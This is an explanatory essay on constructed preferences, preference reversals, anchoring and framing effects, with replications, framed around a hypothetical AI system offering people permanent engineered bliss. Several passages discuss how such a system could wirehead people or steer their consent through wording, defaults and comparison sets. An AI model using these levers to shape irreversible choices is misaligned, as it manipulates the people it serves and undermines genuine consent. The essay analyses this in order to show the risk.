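# Constructed preferences and framing effects when people evaluate unfamiliar options

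## What it means to construct a preference

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, rather than one they retrieve from memory. The idea comes from behavioural decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose, and grew out of experiments in which people ranked the same options differently depending on how the experimenter asked. A related concept is the framing effect, a change in choice that comes from describing the same option in a different but equivalent way. People construct much more of their preference when weighing up something unfamiliar, such as an operation or an offer that nobody has made before, than when ordering their usual coffee.

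Suppose an AI system offers a person engineered bliss, meaning lasting, intense wellbeing that comes from drugs, brain stimulation or simulation. The procedure is safe, the effect is permanent and the person is free to refuse. The system still has to word the offer, and it could truthfully write either "you will never be unhappy again" or "you will lose the ability to be unhappy".

An AI system would "wirehead" the people it serves if it directly increased their feeling of satisfaction, for example by stimulating the brain's reward circuits, instead of bringing about the things they want. Asking for their consent seems like a safeguard, because anyone who cares about more than feeling good can refuse. Asking works best if the person already has a preference about this kind of bliss that the question reveals.

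### The standard theory of choice

Economists have traditionally assumed that people are rational agents with "stable, well-defined preferences", a belief that Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, count among the things that distinguish economics from the other social sciences. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), sets out what the assumption involves. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Given such a ranking, an economist can assign each option a number, its utility, and treat choice as picking the option with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, people are assumed to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

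Completeness is a strong assumption. For the bliss offer, it means that everyone alive already ranks permanent bliss against their current life.

The theory also requires the ranking to stay the same when the question is asked differently. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of an option lead to the same choice. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing between two things and putting a price on each, give the same ranking. Slovic illustrates procedure invariance with weight. Two objects can be compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale, and the order is the same. If a stone outweighed a brick on the balance but the brick outweighed the stone on the scale, it would be hard to know what "heavier" meant.

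### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Something very similar happens with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people attend mainly to the odds when they choose between bets and mainly to the prize when they put a price on them. So they built pairs of bets with almost the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a modest win (the likely bet), and the other offered a smaller chance of a big win (the long shot).

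A pair from their third experiment, which they played out on a roulette wheel for points that converted to money, looked like this:

| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35/36 | 11/36 |
| Points to win | 400 | 1,600 |
| Points to lose otherwise | 100 | 150 |
| Expected value | (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 | (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 |

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had seen this pair of bets three times and chosen the likely bet each time. He had also priced each bet three times, and he always put a higher price on the long shot. He priced the likely bet at 400 every time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550.

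The student had nothing to gain by inflating his prices, because his best strategy was to name exactly what each bet was worth to him. The experimenter spun the wheel to produce a counteroffer. If it equalled or beat the student's price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise he played the bet.

A student who prefers the likely bet but puts a higher price on the long shot can lose points repeatedly if he sticks to both answers. Suppose the experimenter owns both bets. She sells him the long shot for 550 points, the last price he gave for it. He prefers the likely bet, so he agrees to swap. She then buys the likely bet back for 400, also his price. She now holds both bets and 150 of his points, and can start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed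 an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they truly felt.

This pattern was common in the first experiment, in which 173 students chose between bets and named selling prices for them, with imaginary stakes. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare. Students who reversed reported feeling as strongly about their choices as consistent students did, so they were not indifferent.

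Lichtenstein and Slovic used a small model to test whether carelessness could explain these answers. They assumed that a person truly prefers the likely bet with probability *p*, and errs at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The proportions of the four possible answer patterns then yield a value for *p*(1 − *p*), which can never exceed 0.25. All three experiments gave a value of about 0.27 or more, so random errors around a single true preference cannot account for the answers.

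The wording of the pricing question mattered too. When the researchers asked students for the most they would pay to play, instead of the least they would take to sell, the average price for a long shot fell from $3.56 above expected value to slightly below it. Reversals became less frequent but did not disappear.

Because results from students playing for small sums are easy to dismiss, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved to a casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes a game that a professional dealer ran on the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas. The 44 people who finished it bought their own chips, mostly at five or ten cents each. When choosing between two bets with positive expected value, they picked the one likelier to win 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the long shot higher. For bets with negative expected value, which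 players would pay to avoid, the predicted reversal ran the other way and appeared in 76% of the relevant cases. This second result counts against the idea that players overpriced the long shots to keep them and enjoy the gamble, since the same enjoyment would have weakened the reversal on bad bets.

Their explanation is that pricing gives people a starting point that choosing doesn't. Someone pricing an attractive bet begins with the amount to win, which is already in money, and adjusts it downwards for the odds, but not by enough. The bet that is likely to win needs hardly any adjustment, so almost all of the error is in the price of the long shot.

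As Slovic recounts, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen objections to the finding, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. In 1979 they published experiments designed to discredit it, but the reversals still occurred. Later work narrowed down which part of the standard theory had failed. If a person values a bet and their stated price for it equally, a reversal means their preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. If they value the two differently, the reversal violates procedure invariance instead. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these violations in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of cash between a person's two prices and having the person choose between it and each bet. Someone who had priced the long shot above that sum but chose the cash over it had overpriced the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were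 circular, while the other 90% violated procedure invariance, most often because people overpriced the long shot.

Two teams eventually eliminated the preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This fits the view that people discover their preferences through practice, but someone who accepts an offer of permanent bliss can't practice by making the choice again.

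### Three umpires

Slovic opens his article with three views of what people report when they say what something is worth to them. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated these views with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist in people as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people often form a value when somebody asks for it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on reversals fitted the third view best.

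The casino results are evidence against the multiplication-table view, because a person who simply knew the order of two bets would give the same order whether choosing or pricing. The body-temperature view is harder to rule out, because its defender can reply that choice measures preference accurately and pricing does not. The finding about overpricing seems to support this reply, but Slovic points out that "overpricing" only describes a gap between price and choice, which does not show that the choice reflected the person's true preference.

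Another experiment he describes, by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, makes it even harder to decide which method measures preferences well. Respondents compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to favour the attribute that gives the best reason, here lives saved, while filling in a number makes them trade lives against money explicitly. Either response could be seen as the more considered judgement.

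Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people often build their preferences on the spot rather than read them off a master list. They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or bring in new considerations that favour one option until the decision feels easy. His claim still allows for many settled preferences about ordinary things.

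### Why an unfamiliar option invites construction

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, start from the observation that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to derive specific preferences from more basic values. The customer buying coffee relies mostly on memory, recalling earlier cups and roughly what one costs. A person facing the bliss offer has relevant basic values, such as wanting to be happy or wanting to see a child grow up, but no earlier choice to recall and no familiar scale for judging permanent bliss. Which of those values come to mind, and how much weight each gets, is not yet settled when the person is asked.

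In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues, which Slovic also reports, people compared an improvement in air quality with an upgraded computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put the higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way. Price tags give people a scale for valuing a computer in dollars, but they have no such scale for clean air. When choosing, however, they have nobler reasons to favor the clean air.

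A preference that someone builds for one decision may not last much beyond it. Simon et al. (2007) found that people's preferences shifted as they made up their minds, and that the shifts had faded a week later and, in a second experiment, within fifteen minutes. They suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without binding themselves for future ones. For most decisions that is harmless or even useful. But permanent bliss would long outlast the preference that led someone to accept it, and being blissful would leave that person disinclined to object.

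This complicates consent. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, described the common assumption among people who study values that a careful question neutrally measures an existing opinion. Informed consent in medicine relies on a similar assumption, that the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the preference. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose argument Slovic summarises, replied that these roles can't be kept separate if patients construct their preferences while the doctor informs them and frames the options. In his view, the doctor is then helping to make the preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. He had no simple rules for doing this. An AI system that writes the bliss offer is in the doctor's position. It can influence the answer in at least three ways, none of which should matter, under the standard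 theory, to someone who has a settled preference and can refuse without losing anything.

The most obvious influence on a constructed preference is how the option is described. "Never unhappy again" and "unable to be unhappy" bring different reasons to mind. A question asked beforehand can also change how people see an option. Researchers used one to get people to treat the same poetry reading as either something they would pay to attend or something they would have to be paid to attend.

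The default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. The system could begin the procedure on Friday unless the person objects, or wait until the person asks for it. The person can accept or refuse either way, but silence counts as acceptance in the first case and refusal in the second.

The system also chooses the comparison set, the alternatives it shows alongside the offer. It might present bliss on its own, next to the person's present life, or next to a milder version that wears off after a year. One student in the 1971 experiments noticed this influence on himself. He explained that he had picked the likely bet when he saw the two together, but his idea of what the long shot was worth changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

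## A poetry reading that people would pay for or be paid for

The gamblers in Las Vegas could not settle on what a bet was worth, but they all knew that winning was better than losing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked whether people always know if an experience is good or bad. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom has to whitewash a fence. He acts as if the chore were a rare treat, and his friends end up paying him for a turn and enjoying it. The experiments tried to influence how people saw an experience with an opening question, as Tom did with his acting.

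### One reading, two opening questions

The researchers told 146 marketing students at Berkeley that their professor, Ariely, would read aloud from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for fifteen minutes the following week. They asked half of the students whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and only 3% said yes. They asked the other half whether they would attend in return for $2, and 59% said yes. They then told all the students that the reading would be free and offered to email them the time and place. Of the students first asked about paying, 35% wanted the email, compared with 8% of those first asked about being paid.

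A free reading is the same event whichever question people answered first, so under the standard theory the two groups should have been about equally keen to attend.

A second experiment, in a large class at MIT, also asked for prices. Students first considered either paying or being paid $10 for ten minutes of poetry, then priced one, three and six minutes. On average, those who had considered paying offered money and those who had considered being paid demanded it. Ariely later reported that the offers ran from $1 to about $4 and the demands from $1 to $5. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. The researchers then swapped the questions between the groups and asked about taking part in a study of decision-making. Students who had offered money for poetry now demanded it for the study, and the other group did the reverse, so a difference in generosity between the groups cannot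 explain the result. One weakness of the design is that students who had first considered being paid were then asked for the least they would accept, which gave them little opportunity to say they would enjoy the reading.

The third experiment removed this weakness. The professor first read to another MIT class for about a minute, so that the students knew what they were pricing. He said seats were limited and he wanted to give them to the most interested people. Each student then wrote down the last digit of their social security number. Those with an odd digit answered whether they would attend if they received that many dollars, and those with an even digit answered whether they would pay that many. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that the digit alone decided which one they answered. On the back, both groups worked through the same list of 21 prices, from receiving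 $10 to paying $10, with a free reading in the middle.

Of the 35 students who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free. Of the 46 who had considered being paid, 9% would.

Ariely and colleagues designed this version to exclude two rival explanations. One is that students learn something about the reading from the question. A professor who asks whether you would attend if paid presumably expects you to dislike the reading, so it would be sensible to expect the same. But these students had just heard a sample and could see that a digit of their own had determined which question they got, so they had no reason to infer anything from it. The other explanation is that students guess what the experimenter wants and answer accordingly. Ariely and colleagues reply that any such pressure would have been the same in both groups. This reply is a little weaker, because a student might still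 suppose that the professor wanted the question she got to affect her. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) mentions an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, also using social security numbers, in which 57% of participants thought that the experimenter wanted the number to influence their judgement.

Even the students who had considered paying would on average have needed $1.13 to attend the Whitman reading, compared with $4.46 for the others. The opening question did change how many students wanted to go at all. The size of the digit made no difference, so students who had considered paying $8 were no keener than those who had considered paying $2. It seems that students mainly learned from the question whether the reading was something people pay for or get paid for.

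### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

An anchor is a number or question that people encounter before they value something and that pulls their valuation towards it. Two years earlier, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had reported six experiments with anchors in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real, and the rules made it best to answer honestly.

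These are the average prices for two of the products, with the students grouped by their digits:

| Last two digits | Ordinary wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Every group put a higher price on the rare wine, but students with high digits would pay more than twice as much for the ordinary bottle as students with low digits would pay for the rare one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". People can sensibly judge which wine is worth more, but they have only a very loose idea of how much either is worth.

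The students may have been guessing at the wine's market value, so the researchers turned to unpleasant sounds, which have no market price and which people can sample in full before they decide. In one experiment, 132 people heard thirty seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and the rest were given no amount. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths, and listened whenever a randomly drawn payment exceeded their price. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening.

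With 90 students, longer sounds and stakes ten times as high, anchors from social security numbers had a similar effect. Students with above-average numbers asked for $5.76 on average and the others for $3.55. This experiment also varied the order of the sounds, which shows how much depends on where a person starts:

| | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest sound first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
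| Longest sound first | $5.16 − $3.15 = $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Students in the bottom row heard the sounds in order from right to left. They first asked for $5.16 for 600 seconds, and their price had fallen by $3.15 when they reached the shortest sound. Students who started with the shortest sound asked for $3.78 and went up from there. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but their prices for 300 seconds differed by almost $2 because each group had adjusted from its own first answer.

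Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that a shopper has no exact value for a bottle of wine, only a range of prices she finds acceptable. Say her range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. She would refuse the ordinary bottle at $60 and buy it at $3. But if her digits are 25, she is asked about a price of $25, which falls inside her range, so the range doesn't settle her answer. Suppose she says yes, for whatever reason. Her answer now serves as a precedent. Asked about the rare bottle at $25, she must say yes again, since she knows it is the better wine. When she names the most she would pay for each, both prices have to be at least $25, with the rare wine higher. The account doesn't explain how she decides when a price falls inside her range, or why a higher number raises her valuation.

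It does predict that the first anchor should matter more than later ones. The researchers tested this by playing 44 students three different sounds that were about equally unpleasant. One group considered 10 cents for the first sound, 50 for the second and 90 for the last, while the other group considered the same amounts in the opposite order. By the last sound, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but the group that started at 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents against 45), even though it had just seen 10 cents. The order should not have mattered if the students had treated the amounts as information.

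The yes-or-no answers in this experiment support the same conclusion. For the first sound, 55% of students would listen again for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the last sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. The students seem to have formed an idea of what price to accept during the experiment.

This weakens a common argument for stable preferences. Economists usually test for them by checking that people respond sensibly to changes, for instance by paying more for better goods. The wine buyers pass that test. Someone who remembers all her earlier choices and wants to keep them transitive will never contradict herself, whatever her first choice was.

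This consistency may be limited, though. When students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, their anchor did not affect its rank. Nor did it clearly affect whether they would rather hear the sound or have a finger squeezed in a vise. So the anchor changed the price students put on the sound, but not how bad it seemed compared with other unpleasant experiences. The effect does not depend on money, however. In the last experiment, students chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered three minutes of the sound would endure an average of 162 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 82 seconds for those who had first considered one minute.

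### How the findings fared in replications

Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory at UCLA, using goods that suited undergraduates and computer-generated random numbers. In the original, the correlation between a student's number and the price they named ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When 78 UCLA students stated the most they would pay, the correlations were close to zero for all six goods. The random numbers had at most a weak effect on selling prices. For simple lotteries, such as an even chance of winning $100, the researchers detected no effect, and the largest correlation was 0.08.

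Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small, and goes away for more familiar things such as lotteries. They also note that Chapman and Johnson found a correlation of 0.45 with a more complicated lottery, which paid $287 with a probability of 17% and $18.50 otherwise. If complexity explains the difference, anchors should have the most influence on unfamiliar options, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

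The experiment with sounds did not replicate well either. Maniadis and Fabio Tufano repeated it with the 10-cent and 50-cent anchors and later published the work with John List. Fudenberg and colleagues report that the effect was weaker than in the original and not statistically significant, and that Tufano found no effect with a bad-tasting liquid. These failures are the most troubling for the bliss offer, because people were valuing a feeling rather than a keyboard.

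Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the results for goods disagreed. One possible reason was that people find their social security number meaningful in a way that a computer-generated number is not. So they gave some students anchors from their social security numbers and had others draw from a deck of numbered cards. Both kinds of anchor worked equally well. It also made no clear difference whether the students took part in class or in a laboratory, whether the researchers called it an experiment, or whether students first recalled what they had paid for similar things.

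In the first of these studies, students with the highest numbers offered between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much as those with the lowest, whereas the original ratios were between two and three and a half. Yoon and colleagues pooled 30 items from five studies and found a correlation of 0.27. On average, an extra dollar in the anchor added about 23 cents to what people would pay. The effect was stronger when the anchors covered a wide range of plausible prices. That fits the idea of an acceptable range, since a number far outside the range leaves a person with nothing to decide. It may also explain a small part of the UCLA result.

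Maniadis, whose own experiments had found little effect, later helped to combine results from a larger set of studies and got almost the same figure. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies from 24 articles and estimated the correlation between anchors and people's prices at 0.267, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.194 to 0.338. This means that the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices. The correlation was 0.205 for openly random anchors and 0.415 for anchors with some relevance to the item, such as a price that somebody else had paid. Using real money did not discernibly reduce the effect. Results varied a great deal between studies, and later studies tended to find smaller effects. Li and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they warn that small studies with weak results may be missing, which would make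 the 0.267 estimate too high.

The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on many kinds of judgements, reports an average gap between high and low anchors of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after corrections for publication bias. Numbers that people merely happen to see have little or no effect. People have to compare their answer with the anchor, as they do when asked whether they would pay that amount.

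An arbitrary opening number does change what people will pay, though usually by much less than the threefold differences in the original experiment. The replications tested whether a number changes a price, and none repeated the poetry reading. The 24 articles that Li and colleagues pooled also don't include the Tom Sawyer experiments. The claim that a question can change whether people want something at all still depends largely on the original team's work, and the most careful of its three experiments had only 81 students. The gap between 49% and 9% might well shrink if someone repeated the experiment with a larger group.

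### An opening question for the bliss offer

Even a much smaller gap would matter for an offer that nobody can take back. The AI system might begin by asking, "What would you give up to feel like this for the rest of your life?" or "What would we have to give you before you agreed to this?" Neither question makes a factual claim, but the first implies that people would give something up for bliss, while the second implies that they would need compensation to accept it.

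Suppose the system asks what a person would give up for bliss, and she comes to see it as worth having. When it then asks about one year, ten years and a lifetime, she offers more each time. If it had first asked how much compensation she would want, she might have demanded more for each longer period, just as students demanded more for six minutes of Whitman than for one. Her answers would be consistent in both conversations, so the system would learn very little by checking them for contradictions about whether she had a preference before it spoke to her.

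The researchers could detect the arbitrary part only because they compared people who had heard different openings. A person who receives one offer hears only one opening, so they can't make that comparison. The system, or whoever supervises it, could make it by varying the opening across many people, and could also calculate how many of them have a stable answer.

Talking it over with friends might not help if they had all heard the same opening question. Ariely and colleagues had students bid against each other, in groups of six to eight, to earn money by listening to the unpleasant sound. Bids moved closer together within each group but stayed far apart between groups that had first considered different amounts. Groups that had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per sound, while those that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents. Given how the other sound experiment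 fared, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Ariely and colleagues limit their claim by accepting that some experiences are plainly good or bad, and they chose poetry because it is somewhat ambiguous. The feeling of bliss is plainly good by definition, but the offer also includes never grieving for anyone again, and perhaps no longer caring about things that matter to the person now. Ariely and colleagues think that decisions about marriage or emigration are even more open to arbitrary influence than their poetry reading, because they mix so many good and bad experiences that are hard to add up. The bliss offer is similarly hard to add up, at least for people whose lives are going reasonably well. Someone in constant pain may already have a clear preference, and so may someone who has always believed that happiness has to be earned. Even for the Whitman reading, about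 half of the students who had first considered paying would not have gone for free.

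## A medical treatment described by survival or by death

A bad decision about a poetry reading wastes a quarter of an hour. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. This choice is much more like the bliss offer, because most people who face it have never made one like it before, surgery can't be undone, and a mistake may be fatal.

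### The same patients, counted alive or dead

The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose a treatment. Some read how many patients in every hundred would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery, alive | Radiation, alive | Surgery, dead | Radiation, dead |
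|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

Surgery is more dangerous than radiation at first but better in the long run. Subtracting the number of patients alive from 100 gives the number dead, so description invariance requires the same choice in both versions. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 217 people who read about survival chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

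Those figures cover only 553 of the 1,153 respondents. The researchers also varied whether the treatments were named and whether people saw life expectancies instead of probabilities. People chose surgery more often when it was named and when they saw life expectancies. This may be why other accounts of the study give a smaller overall gap, with the share choosing surgery falling from 75% to 58%.

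Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students with statistical training, than for patients. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on Statistics.com, says that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about deaths. Later research also found doctors as easily influenced as patients. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a study in which people judged a treatment most beneficial when they read the relative reduction in mortality and least beneficial when they read survival rates. For example, a drug that cuts deaths from two in a hundred to one in a hundred halves mortality but raises survival only from 98% to 99%.

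### Deaths that add up to more than a hundred

Some of the original effect may have come from a misunderstanding. The deaths in the table are running totals, so the 32 deaths within a year of surgery include the 10 at the start. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that many readers add the figures together. These readers would count 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths from surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 from radiation, and conclude that surgery kills more people even in the long run. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are clearly among the 90 who survived the operation.

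Macchi and Zulato first gave 150 students in Milan the original problem, which presents deaths as running totals. Of those who read about survival, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read about deaths, and some students complained that the deaths added up to more than 100. With 180 other students, the researchers compared the running totals with a version that listed only the new deaths in each period. With running totals, 64% chose surgery in the survival version and 22% in the mortality version. With new deaths listed separately, the shares were 73% and 71%. In a third experiment, just over half of the people who read running totals of deaths said that the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read separate figures.

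This objection is serious because people who think that surgery kills more patients are comparing different treatments from everyone else. But misreading may not explain all of the original result. The gap in Milan was more than twice as large, so misreading was probably more common there. Two smaller studies that listed deaths separately reached opposite conclusions about whether the effect remained. Misreading also can't explain experiments with a single figure. *Framing effects and rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, cites several in which people were more willing to accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate after five years than one with a 20% mortality rate.

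It is less clear whether wording changes the decisions of real patients. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting examined how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when the physician described the outcomes negatively, but found no significant link between the wording and the choice. However, the physicians tended to describe outcomes similarly, which would make any influence hard to detect.

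### A disease that is expected to kill 600 people

A year before the lung cancer study, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) published a far more famous problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
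|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so the sure programme is the same in both versions. The risky programme is also the same in both, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet most students avoided the risky programme when they read about lives saved and chose it when they read about deaths.

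Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people first adopt a reference point, an outcome they treat as neutral, and then judge other outcomes as gains or losses relative to it. People who read the first version tend to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while those who read the second tend to start from no deaths, so each death is a loss.

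A value function describes how much each gain or loss matters to a person. It flattens out in both directions, so the first hundred lives saved matter more than the next hundred, and the same is true of deaths. It is also steeper for losses, so a loss matters more than an equal gain.

Square roots can stand in for this curve. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme is better. In terms of deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −2√600 / 3 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble is better. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For moderate and high probabilities, these weights are lower than the probabilities themselves, which strengthens both preferences.

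The same square-root approximation fits the lung cancer problem. When people count survivors, the immediate danger of surgery has a weight of √100 − √90 ≈ 0.5, and surgery's advantage after five years has a weight of √34 − √22 ≈ 1.1. When they count deaths, the danger has a weight of √10 ≈ 3.2, and the advantage has a weight of only √78 − √66 ≈ 0.7. The first ten deaths weigh heavily because they are right next to the reference point.

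In both problems, the shape of the curve produces the framing effect. Making losses count double would double every figure in the mortality versions without changing the order of the options. The extra weight of losses matters when an option combines gains with losses, as the bliss offer does.

Either answer to the disease problem is defensible, but framing can also lead people to choose something plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the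 options already combined, all of them chose the better pair.

Tversky and Kahneman contrast this with vision. Someone who looks at a white circle from an angle in dim light still sees it as round and white, because vision automatically corrects for the angle and the light. People don't automatically convert two descriptions of the same choice into a common form.

### How the disease problem has held up

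The effect is one of the most reliable in psychology, although later studies usually find a smaller one than the original. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports an effect size of *d* = 0.60 from Many Labs, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same experiments, and *h* = 0.612 from a survey in 49 countries. *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and *h* measures the distance between two percentages. An *h* of 0.61 would result if about 65% of people chose the sure programme in one version and 35% in the other. The original percentages give an *h* of about 1.05.

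Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to make people less susceptible to the framing effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, compared with 41.0% when they read about deaths. About a quarter of the workers had seen the problem before, but there was no detectable difference in the effect between them and the others.

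*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* draws on answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries. Those who felt more stressed and worried showed a larger framing effect. If this holds for other choices, the people with the most reason to consider permanent bliss may also be the most easily influenced by how it is described. The wording did not detectably affect people's willingness to follow safety guidelines, so wording can change the answer to one question without changing much else.

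As with the lung cancer figures, readers may take the words differently from how the researchers meant them. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The sure programme would then be better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, where at least 400 people would die. Earlier studies typically found no framing effect when they stated what happened to everyone. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested complete descriptions with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios, and still found an effect. Incomplete descriptions can make the effect larger or smaller, but they don't seem to be its only cause.

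### Describing a single feature

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which usually involves a sure outcome and a gamble. In attribute framing, people evaluate one thing, and only the description of one of its features changes. For example, they rate ground beef more highly when the label says it is 75% lean than when it says 25% fat. Attitudes to risk can't explain this difference, since there is no gamble. The usual explanation is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. Kühberger notes that such effects shrink or disappear once people have tried the product.

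The lung cancer problem resembles both the disease problem and the beef label. People choose between two treatments with different risks, but the researchers describe each treatment by simple percentages, as a label describes beef. Positive wording made people avoid the gamble in the disease problem, but it made them more willing to risk dying in surgery in the lung cancer problem. So knowing that a description is positive isn't enough to predict whether it will make people more cautious.

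### What the wording reveals about the speaker

Sher and McKenzie offer a different explanation, in which it may be reasonable to respond to the wording. "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. But a doctor chooses which one to use, and the patient may learn something about the doctor's opinion from that choice. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. They argue that two descriptions are equivalent for a decision only if the listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

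Suppose half of all treatments are unusually dangerous, and doctors mention deaths for 60% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the others. Out of 100 treatments, patients will hear about deaths for 30 dangerous ones and 15 others. A patient who hears about deaths should therefore raise her estimate that the treatment is unusually dangerous from one half to two thirds.

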